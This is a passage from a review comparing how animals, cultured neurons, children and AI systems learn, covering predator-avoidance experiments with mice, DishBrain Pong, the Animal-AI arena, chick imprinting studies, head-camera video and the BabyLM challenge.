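The mice reached the water without a puff on 86 percent of runs and the agent on about 80 percent, but they behaved very differently. The mice visited 77 percent of the arena, while the agent visited only 21 percent. The mice kept close to the walls on about 70 percent of runs, and on about 28 percent they waited near the entrance before setting out. The agent never did either. It finished in about 7 steps on average, while the mice took about 14.

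The difference in experience was probably modest. The agent trained for 100,000 steps of a quarter of a second each, or about seven hours, which equals 14 half-hour mouse sessions. However, Han and colleagues report that mice avoided the robot after a single puff, while the agents usually needed several. They point out that mice inherit a fear of predators, which the agents lack when training starts.

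Han and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. But how much risk the agent takes depends on its rewards, which the researchers chose. They gave it +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for an air puff, because they considered both water and puffs fairly mild. Nobody knows how a mouse weighs the two. If a mouse treats the robot as a real predator, a puff could be far worse for it than a missed drink, and the mouse and the agent would be solving different problems.

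*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar mismatch in a test where rodents swim to a hidden platform. Real mice want to get out of the water, but the simulated agents had no natural dislike of being in the maze.

Changing how the agent responded to danger made it behave more like a mouse. When Han and colleagues multiplied the penalty for puffs by 200 during training, the agent explored more widely and began to follow the walls, but it still didn't wait. They then added a penalty for situations in which its value estimates for different actions varied widely, as they did when the robot approached. With both changes, the agent waited on about 32 percent of runs and took about 14 steps, and its overlap with the places the mice visited rose from 21 to 86 percent. The researchers were trying to reproduce the mice's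 behaviour, though, and the modified agent was cautious only with certain settings.

Rewards may not explain the whole difference. If every failed run ended in one puff, an agent that succeeded 86 percent of the time would earn 0.72 per run on average, and one that succeeded 80 percent of the time would earn 0.60. The agent's training also favoured quicker rewards, but seven extra steps would reduce their value by only about 3.5 percent. So if caution made the mice more successful, the agent would have earned more by being cautious too, even under its original rewards. The agent may have settled on a decent strategy without finding a better one, or waiting may work less well against the simulated robot.

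Han and colleagues also let GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, control the simulated mouse. Its output described its movement as cautious, but it then headed for the goal much as the standard agent had. The researchers describe their instructions as neutral, but they asked the model for a small move every time and included an example of a move towards the goal, which may have discouraged waiting. They also ran fewer trials because of the cost.

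### Cultured neurons playing Pong

The smallest biological learners in these comparisons were cultures of neurons. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew cortical neurons on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Each started with about a million cells, roughly as many as a honeybee has neurons. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company that developed the system, which it calls DishBrain.

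Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its horizontal position. The program measured activity in other regions of the culture and moved the paddle up or down depending on which were more active. The culture received a brief, regular burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and four seconds of random stimulation when it missed.

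Food and water can't serve as rewards for cells in a dish, so the researchers based this feedback on the free energy principle. According to this theory, systems such as brains act to make their sensations more predictable. If that's right, neurons should change their activity to avoid the random stimulation, and so hit the ball more often.

The cultures had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes of a 20-minute session than in the first five, while control sessions without cells, or without information about the ball, showed no improvement. In a further experiment, cultures improved significantly only when they got both kinds of feedback, and not when silence replaced the stimulation or when the game simply carried on after a miss.

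The improvement was small and may not have lasted. The human cultures started out worse than the controls, so part of their gain was catching up. The cultures also played no better on later test days than on the first, so it's hard to tell lasting learning from a short-term adjustment. The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures. Sessions from the same culture aren't independent, so the study's tiny p-values probably overstate how certain the result is.

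Kagan and colleagues define the "sentience" in their title as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require the cells to feel anything.

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi, 2024) compared the cultures with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. The full version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), explains that each algorithm got 70 rallies of training to match the roughly 69 that a culture played in a 20-minute session. The researchers repeated the training from 150 random starting points and rescaled each run to 20 minutes.

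In the last 15 minutes, the cultures made more hits per rally than any of the algorithms, which barely improved. The cultures' lead was less consistent on other measures. For example, when the algorithms received images of the game, the mouse cultures had significantly more long rallies than PPO but not than DQN or A2C.

None of the players did very well. A 20-minute session with 69 rallies allows about 17 seconds per rally. Feedback and a pause after each miss take eight seconds, so the culture plays for about nine seconds before missing.

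Seventy rallies is also very little training for these algorithms. DQN's standard Atari training covers about 39 days of play, about 2,800 times as long as one session. A fixed limit on experience is a fair way to test sample efficiency, but the result applies only to that limit and to algorithms normally trained on far more data. Model-based agents would probably have done better. Prior experience also differed, since the 24 cultures played 262 sessions in total, about 11 each, while every run of an algorithm started from scratch.

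The format of the algorithms' input may have put them at a further disadvantage. Khajehnejad and colleagues tried two simpler formats in case images were too hard to learn from in so little time. One gave the change in the ball's and paddle's coordinates between two frames, which reveals how they are moving but not where they are. The other gave the ball's position but not the paddle's. The paper describes the cultures' input as reflecting the ball's position relative to the paddle, which is what a player needs. Missing information like this can matter more than the learning method, as it did for the DQN in the maze.

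Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that if simple cultures can compete with these algorithms, making AI systems larger may not be enough to match biological learning. But the experiment didn't test larger AI systems. The cultures may have needed fewer rallies to improve, but they were also far larger than the algorithms' networks. A culture had about a million cells, while the networks used with the simpler formats had no hidden layers and only a handful of parameters. By Carlsmith's method, just determining when a million neurons fire would take at least 10^8 FLOP/s.

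## Animal cognition tests given to AI systems

It's hard to judge a learner's general ability from one maze or one game. Comparative psychologists, who study how mental abilities differ between species, therefore give animals sets of small tests, each aimed at a single ability. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated arena where programs can take the same kind of test. In the published results, children did much better than programs on most of the tests. The project also aimed to compare programs with animals, but apparently has not yet done so.

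### Inside the arena

The arena is a fenced square 40 units wide, and the agent is a ball one unit across. The agent gets a first-person image of the arena and information about its own speed. At each time step it can push itself forwards or backwards, turn six degrees to either side, or do both. It can't jump or pick things up, but it can climb ramps and push boxes.

Coloured balls stand in for food. A green ball adds reward and ends the test, a yellow ball adds reward without ending it, and a red ball subtracts reward and ends it. Red patches of floor also end the test, while orange patches reduce reward for as long as the agent stands on them. The agent loses a little reward at every step, which gives it a reason to hurry, as hunger does for an animal. Experimenters can build copies of standard laboratory apparatus from walls, transparent barriers, tunnels, ramps and movable blocks. They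 can also simulate darkness by sending the agent a black image.

One test is for object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. In an example from *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), the agent can't move at first and watches a green ball drop behind a wall. Once it can move, it has to go around the wall to reach the ball, which it can no longer see.

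An agent could pass this test without understanding that the ball still exists, for example by looking behind every wall it meets. To rule this out, an experimenter can add a second wall and start the agent on a raised platform that it can't climb back onto, so that it has to commit to one side. The ball should also fall on the left as often as on the right, in case the agent favours one side. Experimenters who test chicks sometimes use two screens, one too small to hide the object. A chick that searches only behind the larger screen is probably taking the object's size into account.

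A failure can be misleading too, because the agent may not have noticed the falling ball or may be bad at getting around walls. So the agent should also take a version of the test in which the ball stays in view, and another in which the agent has to go around a wall to reach food that never moved.

### The 2019 Animal-AI Olympics

The researchers first used the arena for a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics, which attracted over 60 entries. They wrote 300 tests in ten categories: food retrieval, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, generalisation, internal models, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning. Each test had three slightly different versions, making 900 in all. An agent passed if its total reward was above a set threshold, which usually meant collecting as much food as possible in the time allowed.

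The tests were secret, and entrants knew only the name and a brief description of each category. They had about four months to train an agent in any arenas they chose to build, and they could submit agents to a private server that returned scores.

Denys Makoviichuk won with an agent called Trrrrr, and the agents ironbar and Sirius came second and third. Trrrrr used a network with some memory of earlier steps, along with PPO, one of the algorithms that Khajehnejad and colleagues compared with cultured neurons. Makoviichuk built training arenas by hand, watched how the agent behaved, and adjusted its training to correct its mistakes. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps.

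*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) sorts the tests into 12 types to analyse the results. Its baseline is a simple program that does not learn. The program compares the colours on the left and right of its view, then moves towards the colours of food and away from the colours of danger. The table shows the percentage of tests of each type passed by this program, the average for the entries that beat it overall, and the best entry's score. The best scores in different rows may belong to different entries.

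| Type of test | What the agent has to do | Colour-following program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Deal with one kind of object at a time | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-maze | Choose between two visible options | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detour | Go around a barrier to reach food | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial maze | Collect food from several arms without repeating any | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
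| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be by ruling out other places | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | Wait for a larger reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will end up | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
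| Tool use | Use one object to get at another | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Generalisation | Cope with new colours or unexpected situations | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The entries did best when they could see the food and move straight towards it, and worst when they had to remember where food had gone, infer where it was, or move something to reach it. Even the best entry passed fewer than a third of the detour tests, which include the transparent cylinder that MacLean and colleagues used with animals. The average entry did worse than the colour-following program on three types of test. Trrrrr and ironbar stood out for their relatively even scores across the types.

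### Children and later agents

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition entries, leaving out children and programs that had done badly on the basic food tests. The children played 40 of the tests as an online game. The researchers chose four tests at random from each of the ten categories, which they treated as levels of increasing difficulty.

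The children earned 61 percent of the possible points on average and the programs earned 34 percent. Ironbar and Trrrrr each earned about 49 percent. Children and programs did not differ significantly on the first two levels, food retrieval and preferences, but the children did significantly better on the other eight. At least six children solved every one of the 40 tests.

Some of the conditions favoured the children. They had twice as long as the programs to finish each test, partly to allow for their slower reactions. They also watched a two-minute video of the rules, could practise in tutorial rounds as often as they liked, and may have improved as they went through the 40 tests. But the winning programs had trained in the arena for tens of millions of steps.

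Changing the colours of the walls, floor and ceiling greatly lowered the programs' scores on a simple food test. Voudouris and colleagues take this as evidence that the programs relied on irrelevant cues. They also suggest that changing the positions of the agent and the food disrupted the programs on a detour test, but the evidence is weak. Scores differed significantly from those on an earlier version of the test with one arrangement (p = 0.03) and not quite significantly with the other (p = 0.054), and these results are too similar to show that the arrangement mattered.

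For their 2023 paper, Voudouris and colleagues tested newer agents on all 900 versions. Dreamer-v3 is a model-based agent with 200 million parameters that had achieved the best results at the time in the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained it and a standard version of PPO for 25 million steps each. Both trained on one of the three versions of every test, so they had practised on a third of the 900 versions and on close variants of the rest.

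Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have come only 25th in the competition. A hand-coded agent that steers towards food would have come 27th, an agent that acts at random 60th, and PPO 61st out of 64. Trrrrr, the competition winner, was also a PPO agent, but it had trained for 70 million steps in arenas that Makoviichuk designed, so the basic algorithm alone can't explain the difference between first and 61st place. This fits Beyret and colleagues' earlier warning that these scores measure an algorithm and its training arenas together.

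Voudouris and colleagues describe children as 47 times more likely to pass a test than the random agent, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in success rates. Under their statistical model, the random agent passes about 5 percent of tests on the food retrieval level, Dreamer-v3 24 percent, Trrrrr and ironbar about 52 percent, and children 70 percent, so children are about 15 times as likely to pass as the random agent. The model also assumes the same gap in odds on every level, but Trrrrr and ironbar actually did better than children at food retrieval and much worse on harder levels.

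### Language models in the arena

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the children's 40 tests to three language models that also accept images: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None had any special training for the arena. Each model received a picture of the arena and could write out its reasoning before replying with short commands, such as to go forward ten units or turn 90 degrees. The program carried out the commands and sent back a new picture.

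The models passed some tests on the first two levels but few on the rest. On every level, they did no better than the ten best competition entries and worse than the children. The researchers also showed the models an example of a solved test, to match the video the children had seen. On the three easiest levels, this made little difference overall. GPT-4o improved on the obstacle tests, reaching the lower end of the children's typical range, but each model had only 12 attempts per level.

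The controls made the tests harder for the models. A model that turned right around got no picture until it had finished, so it could miss food off to the side. Models often aimed slightly wrong and ran past the food, whereas the children and the competition agents could correct their course at every step. The models were also limited to 30 sets of commands per test, to save money, and they started each test with no record of the previous ones.

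These three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published results for a later language model in this arena. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis*, a related 2025 benchmark of skills such as pointing, spatial reasoning and planning, reports a score of 52 percent for GPT-5, the best of 20 models, compared with 89 percent for five human volunteers. Models taking that benchmark answer questions about images and can't move around, so the results don't show how GPT-5 would do in the arena. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

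In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Rodent Behavioral Neuroscience Paradigms*, Bugaud (2026) tested language models on text versions of tasks that neuroscientists give to rodents. The open-weight models did well below approximate reference scores for rodents, especially when they had to navigate or keep track of what had happened within a trial. But one model's score ranged from 20 to 57 percent depending only on how the text interface was set up.

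Researchers have also begun to test object permanence in models that generate video. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 300-question exam, ranks 14 of these models on it using human ratings, and provides 1.5 million training examples. A model trained on these examples did best in its category. This suggests that training helps models deal with hidden objects, but an animal experimenter would want to know how closely the exam resembles the training examples.

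### The missing animals

Crosby, Beyret and Halina (2019) wrote in *The Animal-AI Olympics* that the competition aimed to compare animals and AI directly. GoodAI, a company that supported the competition, similarly described the goal in *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) as benchmarking AI agents against multiple species. The published studies from the arena have tested programs and children but no animals, so the project has not yet met this aim.

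Beyret and colleagues write that nematode worms can solve some of the easiest tests, and that only animals such as crows and chimpanzees solve the hardest, but they are referring to experiments with real food and obstacles. A crow that pulls food towards itself with a string has a beak, a view from two eyes and years of practice at handling things. An agent in the equivalent test has to hook a U-shaped block around a ball and drag it out of a red zone. We can't assume that a crow would find the simulated version equally easy, or that the two versions require the same skills.

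Testing animals in a simulation seems feasible. Voudouris and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees found hidden fruit in a different virtual world, and another that tested capuchin monkeys' short-term memory in virtual environments. The chimpanzee researchers didn't test any programs in their virtual world. Voudouris and colleagues have suggested giving animals joysticks or touchscreens, or building a real copy of the arena.

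### What a score can show

Comparative psychologists have learned to be careful with test scores, because animals often pass or fail for reasons the experimenter didn't expect. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish performance, which is what a subject does on a test, from competence, which is what it is capable of. In the gravity tests, the average entry did worse than the colour-following program. When Crosby and colleagues watched the agents, they found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of their view, probably because the food in their training had mostly been on the ground. The low scores may therefore reflect a failure to recognise the food rather than a poor grasp of how things fall.

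A pass can be just as misleading if a simple explanation would do, a principle that psychologists call Morgan's canon. The colour-following program passed 41 percent of the numerosity tests without counting anything, so an agent with the same score may have no sense of number. The program only had to move towards whichever side of its view contained more of the right colour. A better test would include cases in which the larger amount of food is farther away and so takes up less of the view.

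Tests also have to suit each subject's body and senses. Food colours matter a lot in the arena, and Voudouris and colleagues asked whether the participating children were colour-blind. Dogs have trouble telling red from green, so a dog playing the game on a screen might touch the red balls as often as the green ones. We would wrongly conclude that it couldn't learn which food was good, even though it might learn easily with blue and yellow balls.

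The interface similarly affects a language model's score. On Bugaud's rodent tasks, the model whose scores varied most scored above 40 percent under one interface and below 40 percent under another. In its own tests of how well language models control simulated machines, the AI company Anthropic pauses the simulation while the model prepares each reply, because many models would otherwise fail simply for being too slow. Mice likewise appear to learn slowly when they have to turn a steering wheel and quickly when they have to explore a maze.

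Practice on one kind of test can also make an AI agent look more generally capable than it is. Beyret and colleagues trained one PPO agent on simple two-by-two mazes and another on arenas with randomly placed walls. The maze-trained agent solved 99 percent of new two-by-two mazes, compared with 64 percent for the other agent. On circular mazes, which neither had seen before, the maze-trained agent solved 41 percent and the other 39 percent, so its lead had come almost entirely from practice on one kind of maze.

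Prior exposure to the tests is harder to rule out for language models, because nobody outside the companies that make them knows exactly what data they were trained on. The Animal-AI tests have been public since the competition ended, so a later model's training data may include descriptions of them. Anthropic added a new pinball task to its tests because descriptions of the classic control tasks are common in training data.

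Researchers can also hold animals and machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation". Voudouris and colleagues give the example of bending wire into a hook, which some crows can do. Children don't reliably think of it until they are 8 to 10, although it looks easy. If we assumed that any child could do it, we would rank a crow that failed below a six-year-old, even though most six-year-olds would probably fail too.

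Beyret and colleagues put human performance on the arena tests at close to 100 percent. That may be true of adults, but the children's average score was below the average pass mark. The children found the tool-use tests hard too, so a program that fails one of those tests isn't necessarily missing an ability that every child has.

### Measuring how fast an agent learns

The scores from these tests measure what an agent can do after training, so they don't measure its sample efficiency. Ironbar trained for 20 million steps and Trrrrr for 70 million, and they did about equally well on the 40 tests also given to children. Ironbar may have learned 3.5 times as efficiently, or Trrrrr may have reached the same score after 10 million steps and then hardly improved, which would make it the faster learner. Researchers would need a learning curve for each agent to find out.

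A full count of experience would also have to include everything that went into the final agent. Makoviichuk trained and corrected the agent over several rounds, and the lessons from earlier rounds shaped the later ones. Feedback from the private server gave all entrants some information about the hidden tests. For the children, the count would include the tutorial rounds and perhaps the hours they had spent on other video games. For a language model, it would include at least an estimate of how much pretraining data describes similar games or physical situations.

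Voudouris and colleagues published learning curves for two new tasks, which come closer to measuring sample efficiency. In one, the agent collects ten pieces of fruit that fall from a tree. After a million training steps, Dreamer-v3 did about as well as an untrained agent that was hand-coded to find food. In the other task, the agent has to press a button to release food, like a rat in a laboratory box. Dreamer-v3 learned this within two million steps, and did better when it started right in front of the button and then gradually farther away. PPO didn't learn to press the button without this help.

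An experimenter could give the same button task to children or monkeys and count how many attempts they need to learn it. In tests of animal ability, researchers often record only the first attempt, which depends on what the animal already knows and how well it can apply that knowledge. A study of learning speed would need to let every subject keep trying, with the same feedback after each attempt, until it could pass reliably in arrangements it hadn't seen before. Mecattaf and colleagues considered a similar approach for language models, in which a model would attempt all 40 tests in one long conversation and could learn from the earlier ones, but they found it too expensive.

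## Machines trained on the experience of young animals and children

In most comparisons between animals and machines, researchers have to guess what the animal learned before the experiment. Justin Wood and his colleagues at Indiana University avoid this by controlling what newborn chicks see, training machines in a simulation of the same surroundings, and giving both the same test. Nobody can raise children this way, but researchers have trained networks on video from cameras that children wore on their heads, and on roughly as many words as a child hears.

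### Chicks that have seen one object

Chicks suit the experiment because they can walk and feed themselves from their first day, so they don't need a parent with them. In Wood's 2013 study, 35 chicks hatched in darkness. The researchers wore night-vision goggles to move each chick to its own white chamber with screens on two walls. The only object on display was a virtual one about 8 centimetres long, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds.

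Newly hatched chicks imprint, becoming attached to something they see in their first days and trying to stay near it. After a week, the researchers used this attachment to test whether the chicks recognised the object. Once an hour, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour. A chick passed the trial if it spent more time near the familiar one. The familiar object appeared from 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new, 14 times each.

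The strange object always appeared from the angles the chick was used to, so on most trials it looked more like the training image, pixel by pixel, than the familiar object did. The chicks still recognised the familiar object from both old and new angles, an ability called view-invariant recognition.

### Networks trained on the chick's view

In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and trained vision transformers on images recorded by a simulated chick as it moved around. The chick recorded ten small images a second, 80,000 for each of the four versions of the chamber. Vision transformers have no built-in assumptions about how the parts of an image relate to each other, and engineers usually expect them to need a lot of data.

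The training used no labels. It adjusted the network so that images from the same 300 milliseconds got similar internal descriptions and other images got different ones. Images taken that close together usually show the same object, so the network can learn that different views belong together. For the test, the researchers froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on the network's descriptions to tell the two objects apart.

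The transformers did as well as the chicks or better. Their scores rose steadily as the number of training images increased from zero to 80,000, and larger transformers needed no more images than smaller ones. Convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, did 7.3 percent better than the transformers.

A later paper, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024), gives scores for many convolutional networks. Five learning methods, each using 10,000 images, scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent, where guessing gives 50. The design of the network mattered a good deal before any training at all:

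| Convolutional network | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Most of the 34-layer network's score came from its architecture, which engineers designed, much as evolution shaped the layout of a chick's visual system. The 4-layer network scored close to chance before training, so its result is better evidence that the chick's view contains enough information to learn from.

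To compare amounts of data, Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain takes in about ten images a second. A chick that is awake half the time then sees about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in its first week. That is nearly 40 times the 80,000 images the networks trained on, and the best network stopped improving after about 20,000. By this estimate, the networks were more sample-efficient than the chicks.

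But the chicks were given a week so that they could finish imprinting, and they may have learned to recognise the object long before it ended. At that image rate, three million images is therefore the most they could have needed. The networks also went through their images 100 times, which added computation but no new samples, so a network with 80,000 images processed 8 million in all.

The networks had two kinds of help that the chicks lacked. One came from the simulated chick, which always looked at the object as it walked, then tilted and turned its head to collect more views. A real chick has to find out for itself that the object is worth looking at.

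The other was the labelled test, in which a linear classifier learned from labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The transformers still matched the chicks when the classifier learned from only one range, but those images were labelled too. In the 2024 paper, the researchers removed the labels by training each network only on the familiar object and then having it redraw images. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers redrew the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one, while the largest transformer showed no significant difference. So networks can recognise the object without labels, but a difference in average error doesn't show that they do it as reliably as a chick.

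In the 2024 paper, many views of one object were roughly as useful for training as views of many objects. Networks trained on video from adults going about their day did about as well on the chick test as networks that had seen only one object in a white box. This undercuts the common inference that image networks need millions of pictures of thousands of kinds of object because they usually train on them.

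Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) tested this more directly in *Computational origins of shape perception*. Before training, their transformers grouped unfamiliar objects by colour. After training on 80,000 images from a chamber with a single object, the transformers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape, as chicks do. When the researchers limited where the simulated chick could look or move, the transformers no longer learned to group by shape.

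Real chicks may manage with less variety. According to *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, they can learn to recognise an object from new angles after seeing three images of it, 15 degrees apart. But a chick that walks around sees each image from many positions, so its retina receives many more than three different images.

### Agents that have to act

Machines do far worse when they have to choose where to move in the chamber. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, trained 312 reinforcement learning agents in the simulated chamber for a million steps each. All the chicks imprinted, but only 37 percent of the agents did. View-invariant recognition appeared in 87 percent of the chicks and 5 percent of the agents.

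Part of this gap probably comes from the agents' rewards. The researchers wanted the agents to learn without outside rewards, as chicks do, so they used a curiosity reward, which an agent gets for seeing images that are new or hard to predict. Chicks, by contrast, stay close to what they know. In the test, 21 percent of the agents tended to go to the strange object. Pak and colleagues interpret this as a failure of vision, because the strange object looked more like the training image. But an agent could also recognise its own object and still go to look at the strange one, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

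To motivate their agents, Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, rewarded them according to how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all the agents then imprinted. The task was also different. For five days, each chick or agent saw one rotating object in front of one background picture and then had to recognise the object in front of other backgrounds.

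The chicks recognised their object whatever was behind it, but none of the agents did. When the familiar and strange objects both appeared on the old background, or both on a new one, the agents chose at random. They did no better with larger networks, a memory, retina-like processing that picks out movement, or ten times as much training. Some agents were given vision systems that other teams had pretrained on huge collections of images. Parts of these systems separated the object from the background, but the agents didn't learn to rely on those parts.

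More data of the same kind couldn't have helped the agents much. The object and the background always appeared together during training, so an agent got the same reward for heading toward either one and couldn't learn which would matter later. The chicks evidently started with a bias toward the object, perhaps a tendency to treat whatever moves as a single thing. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the learners differed in prior knowledge than that they differed in how much they learn from the same data.

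### Learning before hatching

Some of an animal's prior knowledge may come from learning. Before an animal first sees, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) simulated these waves with settings taken from chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later ones to shape, and each layer came to draw on a wider area of the image than the one before. Newborn animals' visual systems have all three features, but the untrained transformers had none.

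Pandey and colleagues take this as support for the view that a general learning system can organise itself without detailed instructions from genes. But genes build the retina that makes the waves, so evolution would still be shaping the training data. This fits Zador's argument that the genome holds compact rules rather than a list of connections. It also means a network starting from random parameters lacks something the chick already has, even when both then see the same chamber.

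Prenatal training of this sort is unlikely to explain everything, because chicks raised in a virtual world where nothing ever passes in front of anything else still succeed on tests of object permanence.

### Cameras on children's heads

Researchers can record only a sample of a child's experience. The main collection, SAYCam, comes from three children who wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) puts the total at 472 hours, including 194 from one child, known as S.

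In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of S's video to train a network to connect words with things. The network saw about 600,000 frames along with 37,500 transcribed utterances, and learned to match each utterance to the frames recorded around the same time. In the test, it had to choose which of four frames from the child's video matched a word such as "ball". It was right about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67 percent.

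A difference of five points is small for 10,000 times as many examples, but the test favoured the smaller network because the frames came from the same home as its training data. Its accuracy fell to about 35 percent on pictures of objects against a white background. The child never took the test, so there is no score to compare with the network's. The network had less than 1 percent of S's experience, since a child who is awake 12 hours a day has about 7,000 waking hours between 6 and 25 months. Its mistakes therefore don't show that it learns less from each hour than a child does.

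The result doesn't seem to depend on one unusual child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data from all three children, and found that networks trained on each child's recordings could learn to connect words with objects.

Recordings of speech are a messy source of word meanings, because parents often talk about things that are out of view. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only 138 hours of SAYCam to train a model of vision and language, after leaving out silent clips, poor transcripts and speech that didn't match the picture. The researchers judged the match with X-CLIP, a network trained on much larger collections of images and text, so a model with far more experience than any child helped to choose the training set.

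Emin Orhan has estimated how much video a network would need to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2021, he trained networks on increasing amounts of video, extended the trend, and got roughly a million to a billion years. In 2023, he increased the network's size and the image resolution along with the amount of data. His new estimate was 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous video, for a network with 2.5 billion parameters.

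The second estimate is also an extrapolation, since his largest network had 633 million parameters and was trained on at most 5,000 hours of video. But the two estimates differ by more than five orders of magnitude, which shows that extending a trend in the amount of data alone is unreliable. The first estimate mostly reflected the limits of small networks with blurry input. Researchers can't yet test the second on children's video, because BabyView, a newer collection that *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) used to train a video model, has about 868 hours, less than a twentieth of the amount needed.

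Video may also be the wrong training data for some kinds of knowledge. Infants look longer at events that break the laws of physics, such as an object passing through a wall. Researchers test video models similarly, by measuring how badly a model predicts possible and impossible versions of the same event. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that training on SAYCam didn't significantly improve a model's results on such a test.

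Infants also learn by acting. They drop things, pull them and put them in their mouths, and their parents react to what they do. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) separates learning by observation from learning by action. A system that only observes can't choose which data to get next, and it has trouble telling causes from coincidences. A baby can test whether a spoon will fall by letting go of it. The network benefits somewhat from the child's choices, because the camera points wherever the child turned to look, but it can't choose data based on what it still has to learn.

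*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) reports that Bowers (2025) argues that training differs so much from a child's learning that we can't learn anything about children's minds from these networks. This is a strong objection to treating a network as a model of a child, but it matters less for whether the data are sufficient. If a network learns something from 61 hours of video, the video must contain enough information to learn it, whatever method the child uses. Failures are harder to interpret, because the network may have lacked touch, action, conversation, an inherited bias or the 99 percent of the child's day that the video left out.

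### Language models on a child's budget of words

A child's experience of language is easier to match, at least in quantity. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train the best language model on a small, fixed amount of text. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence. The text draws on the kinds of language children encounter, such as transcribed speech. In the first year, a third track limited only the amount of text, so entrants could add other material, such as images.

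One of the main tests, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Other tests measure language understanding after fine-tuning, and later rounds added questions about everyday facts.

The first round, in 2023, drew more than 30 entries. ELC-BERT won both fixed-text tracks with a design in which each layer learns how much to use the output of every earlier layer. It scored about 80 percent on BLiMP when trained on 10 million words and 85 percent when trained on 100 million. Individual people choose the expected sentence about 89 percent of the time. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the organisers' report on that round, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words.

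That was an overall result on a particular set of tests, most of them about grammar and short passages. It suggests that most of a large model's training text isn't needed for learning grammar, but it doesn't mean that a model trained on 100 million words has learned as much as one trained on trillions.

Many entrants tried curriculum learning, giving the model easy text first and harder text later, much as parents speak simply to babies. It mostly failed, with modest gains at best. Training on shorter stretches of text worked better, as did having a new model imitate one that had already been trained. Simplified speech may still help children, because parents can adjust to what a particular child has just understood, which a curriculum fixed in advance can't do.

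GPT-BERT won the text tracks in 2024 by learning both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. It scored about 81 percent on BLiMP with the smaller budget and 86 percent with the larger, a gain of only about a point in each case. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry beat the organisers' baseline models in the track that combined text with images.

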